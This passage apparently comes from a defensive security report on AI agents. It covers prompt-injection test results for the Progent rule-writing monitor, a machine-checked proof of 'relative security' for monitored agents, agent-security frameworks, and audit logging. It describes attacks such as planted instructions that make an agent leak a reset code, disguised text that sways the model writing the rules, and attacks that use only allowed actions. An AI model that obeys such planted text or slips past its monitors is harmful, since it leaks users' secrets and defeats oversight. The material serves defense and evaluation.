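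The tests used part of AgentDojo, with eight user tasks from each of three sets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. The figures below are averages of three runs.

| | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Successful attacks, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
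| Successful attacks, office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, mean | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped, but it needed about 15 times as many model calls, and the agent completed far fewer tasks. The office tasks are a weak test of Progent because the small model didn't act on the planted text there even without a defense.

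The adaptive attack succeeded less often overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the instruction to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow it, so the low success rate may partly reflect a weak attack. On the banking tasks, the rate nearly doubled, rising by 1.8 percentage points. That increase is larger than either standard deviation they report (0.7 and 1.3), although they dismiss it as within one standard deviation. It is still small, and we can't tell from three runs of the same tasks how much it would change with other tasks.

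Narisetty and colleagues wrote the attack by hand from a single template, whereas the attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues kept revising theirs. Narisetty's team also didn't try an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow. This omission matters because every attack that got past Alhindi's restricted permissions was of this kind. Narisetty's team accepts these limits and calls the result preliminary.

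The concern about rules written by a model applies to systems other than Progent. A monitor should be small enough for people to check, but nobody can review in advance a rule that a model will write halfway through a task. If untrusted text can reach that model, an attacker has a way to influence the rules. The test used Progent's default configuration, in which updates may widen permissions. It would be safer to let updates only narrow permissions, or to fix the rules before the agent reads anything, as CapScope does.

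Narisetty and colleagues propose that future tests count completed tasks and approval requests and measure the added cost, alongside the attack success rate. A defense judged only on attack success rate could score well by refusing everything or by leaving every hard decision to the user.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

A proof can cover every text an attacker might write, within a mathematical model of the system, whereas tests can only try some of them. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November 2026, provides such proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step.

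The paper's agents follow a plan that a trusted component fixes before any untrusted text arrives. A monitor allows or refuses each tool call. The proofs compare the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text.

An agent leaks a pair of possible secrets, σ₁ and σ₂, if an attacker can send it the same text in two runs and see different results depending on which secret it holds. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, for every pair,

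leak_real(σ₁, σ₂) ⟹ leak_reference(σ₁, σ₂)

where the reference agent starts with the same memory and trusted inputs. In other words, prompt injection doesn't let the attacker distinguish any secrets that the task itself would have kept indistinguishable.

Suppose Alice's agent sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A planted instruction to send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, so the agent still meets the definition. If the instruction also makes the agent send a password reset code, the agent no longer meets it, because the reference agent would never send that code. Nobody has to write a separate policy on what each task may disclose.

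The main theorem concerns a "fence", in which the monitor withdraws tools from the agent. If, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor withdraws every tool that planted text could call and never restores them, every plan is relatively secure. This holds however the model interprets the text, provided that each planted instruction causes a single call, the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, and the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. A fence that comes after the first untrusted read isn't enough, because the model can act in between. A reviewer can test the order by recording when the harness withdraws network access and when the first outside text enters the context.

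The proofs also support having the user approve exact actions. If the user approves only the use of a tool, an attacker can plant text that causes the agent to send something the user did not intend. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can measure timing may still learn whether a secret matches the message.

However, the definition can be too permissive. Suppose an agent's task is to tell people whether they have guessed a secret correctly. If an injection makes the agent reveal the whole secret, the agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two possible secrets, some guess would have told them apart. The paper defines a stricter version for such cases.

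The theorems also depend on seven assumptions about the deployed system:

- Trusted software runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change its steps.
- Every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through the monitor.
- Untrusted text enters the context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- The attacker can't see refusals.
- The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
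- A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted text.
- The attacker can't write to the sources that the plan trusts.

These claims are about a particular installation, so they belong in the reviewer's table. For example, the sixth claim would be false if memory carried over from one session to the next.

The proofs don't cover the failing-tests agent, because it chooses its next action after reading the test output and so has no fixed plan. They also cover only leaks, so an agent that replaced the project's signing key could still count as relatively secure, because replacing the key discloses nothing. A monitor that refuses everything would also pass, so reviewers have to test separately whether the agent can do its job.

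These proofs describe a model of an agent, whereas seL4's cover the kernel's actual code. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* describes a more limited method, in which a program checks every state of a simplified model up to a set size. The project's models cover selected risks, such as whether overlapping requests can exceed the limit on pending pairings. Many have a deliberately broken version that the check must reject, which is good practice for ordinary tests too. But the models can stop matching the code, and the checks don't run automatically when the code changes. Outsiders can't repeat the checks because the models' repository isn't publicly reachable.

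### What the frameworks ask for

A framework can show which tests are missing, though few frameworks specify what result would be good enough.

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announces a guide for companies with three levels of protection and eight steps for putting them in place. According to notes on the guide in jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, reviewers should ask whether a control makes an attack impossible or "just tedious". A control passes if tests show that the agent cannot do what the attack requires. Removing the test runner's network access would pass, but a rate limit would not. Prompts and resistant models would also fail, though they stop some attacks, so the question is most useful for deciding which controls a threat model can depend on.

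Anthropic's announcement names the levels Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but the guide, as quoted in Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide*, names them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. A buyer whose vendor claims to meet the "Advanced" level should ask which list the vendor means.

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists risks such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and supply-chain attacks. Reviewers can best use it to check coverage, by naming at least one test for each relevant risk. Naming tests for all ten risks doesn't show that any of the controls work.

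NIST's work on agents is less complete. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt NIST's catalog of security controls to AI. In October 2026, the project still listed its versions for single agents and groups of agents as proposed, so a vendor can't yet show that it meets them. NIST (2026) published a draft list of attacks on agents in November, with comments open until 18 December.

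Following the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA requires the most operational evidence. An organization should be able to produce results from attacks on its own controls, records of incident drills, proof that its monitors work, and the evidence it retained from any incident. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but companies that deploy them can use much of it.

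### Logs that can reconstruct a task

If the agent pushes its fix with the developer's own token, GitHub will record the push as the developer's. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warns that investigators then can't tell whether a person or an agent was responsible. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the identity of the person or system operating it.

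An investigator also needs to connect the push to the original request. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry on NIST's behalf, among other open questions, how to make such records tamper-proof and tie them to a person's authorization. The parts of the platform that make the decisions already have much of the necessary information.

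| Question | What to record | Where the record should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The sender's permanent ID, the channel, the session and the full message | The gateway |
| What did the model work from? | The sources in its context, and the versions of the model, skills and plugins | The harness |
| What did the platform authorize? | The rules in force, every refusal, and the exact action and approver for each approval | The harness |
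| What ran? | Programs, arguments, script hashes, changed files and network destinations | The sandbox or operating system, and the broker for outside services |

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes among the records an investigation needs. Platforms have to collect these records from the start, because evidence that nobody collected before an incident "does not exist" afterwards (Amazon Web Services, 2026).

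All the records for one task should share an identifier so that an investigator can match them. The harness's record of a tool call shows only that pytest ran, so the investigator needs the sandbox's record to learn which files the tests opened. The model's explanation of its actions is worth keeping too, but planted text can influence it, so it isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted.

Besides going to the append-only storage that Pirch and colleagues recommend, the logs need to identify each credential without containing it.

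A reviewer can test the logs by giving a colleague the logs from one finished repair that the colleague didn't watch. The colleague should be able to identify the person who requested the repair, the rule or approval that allowed the upload, and the exact commit that the agent pushed.
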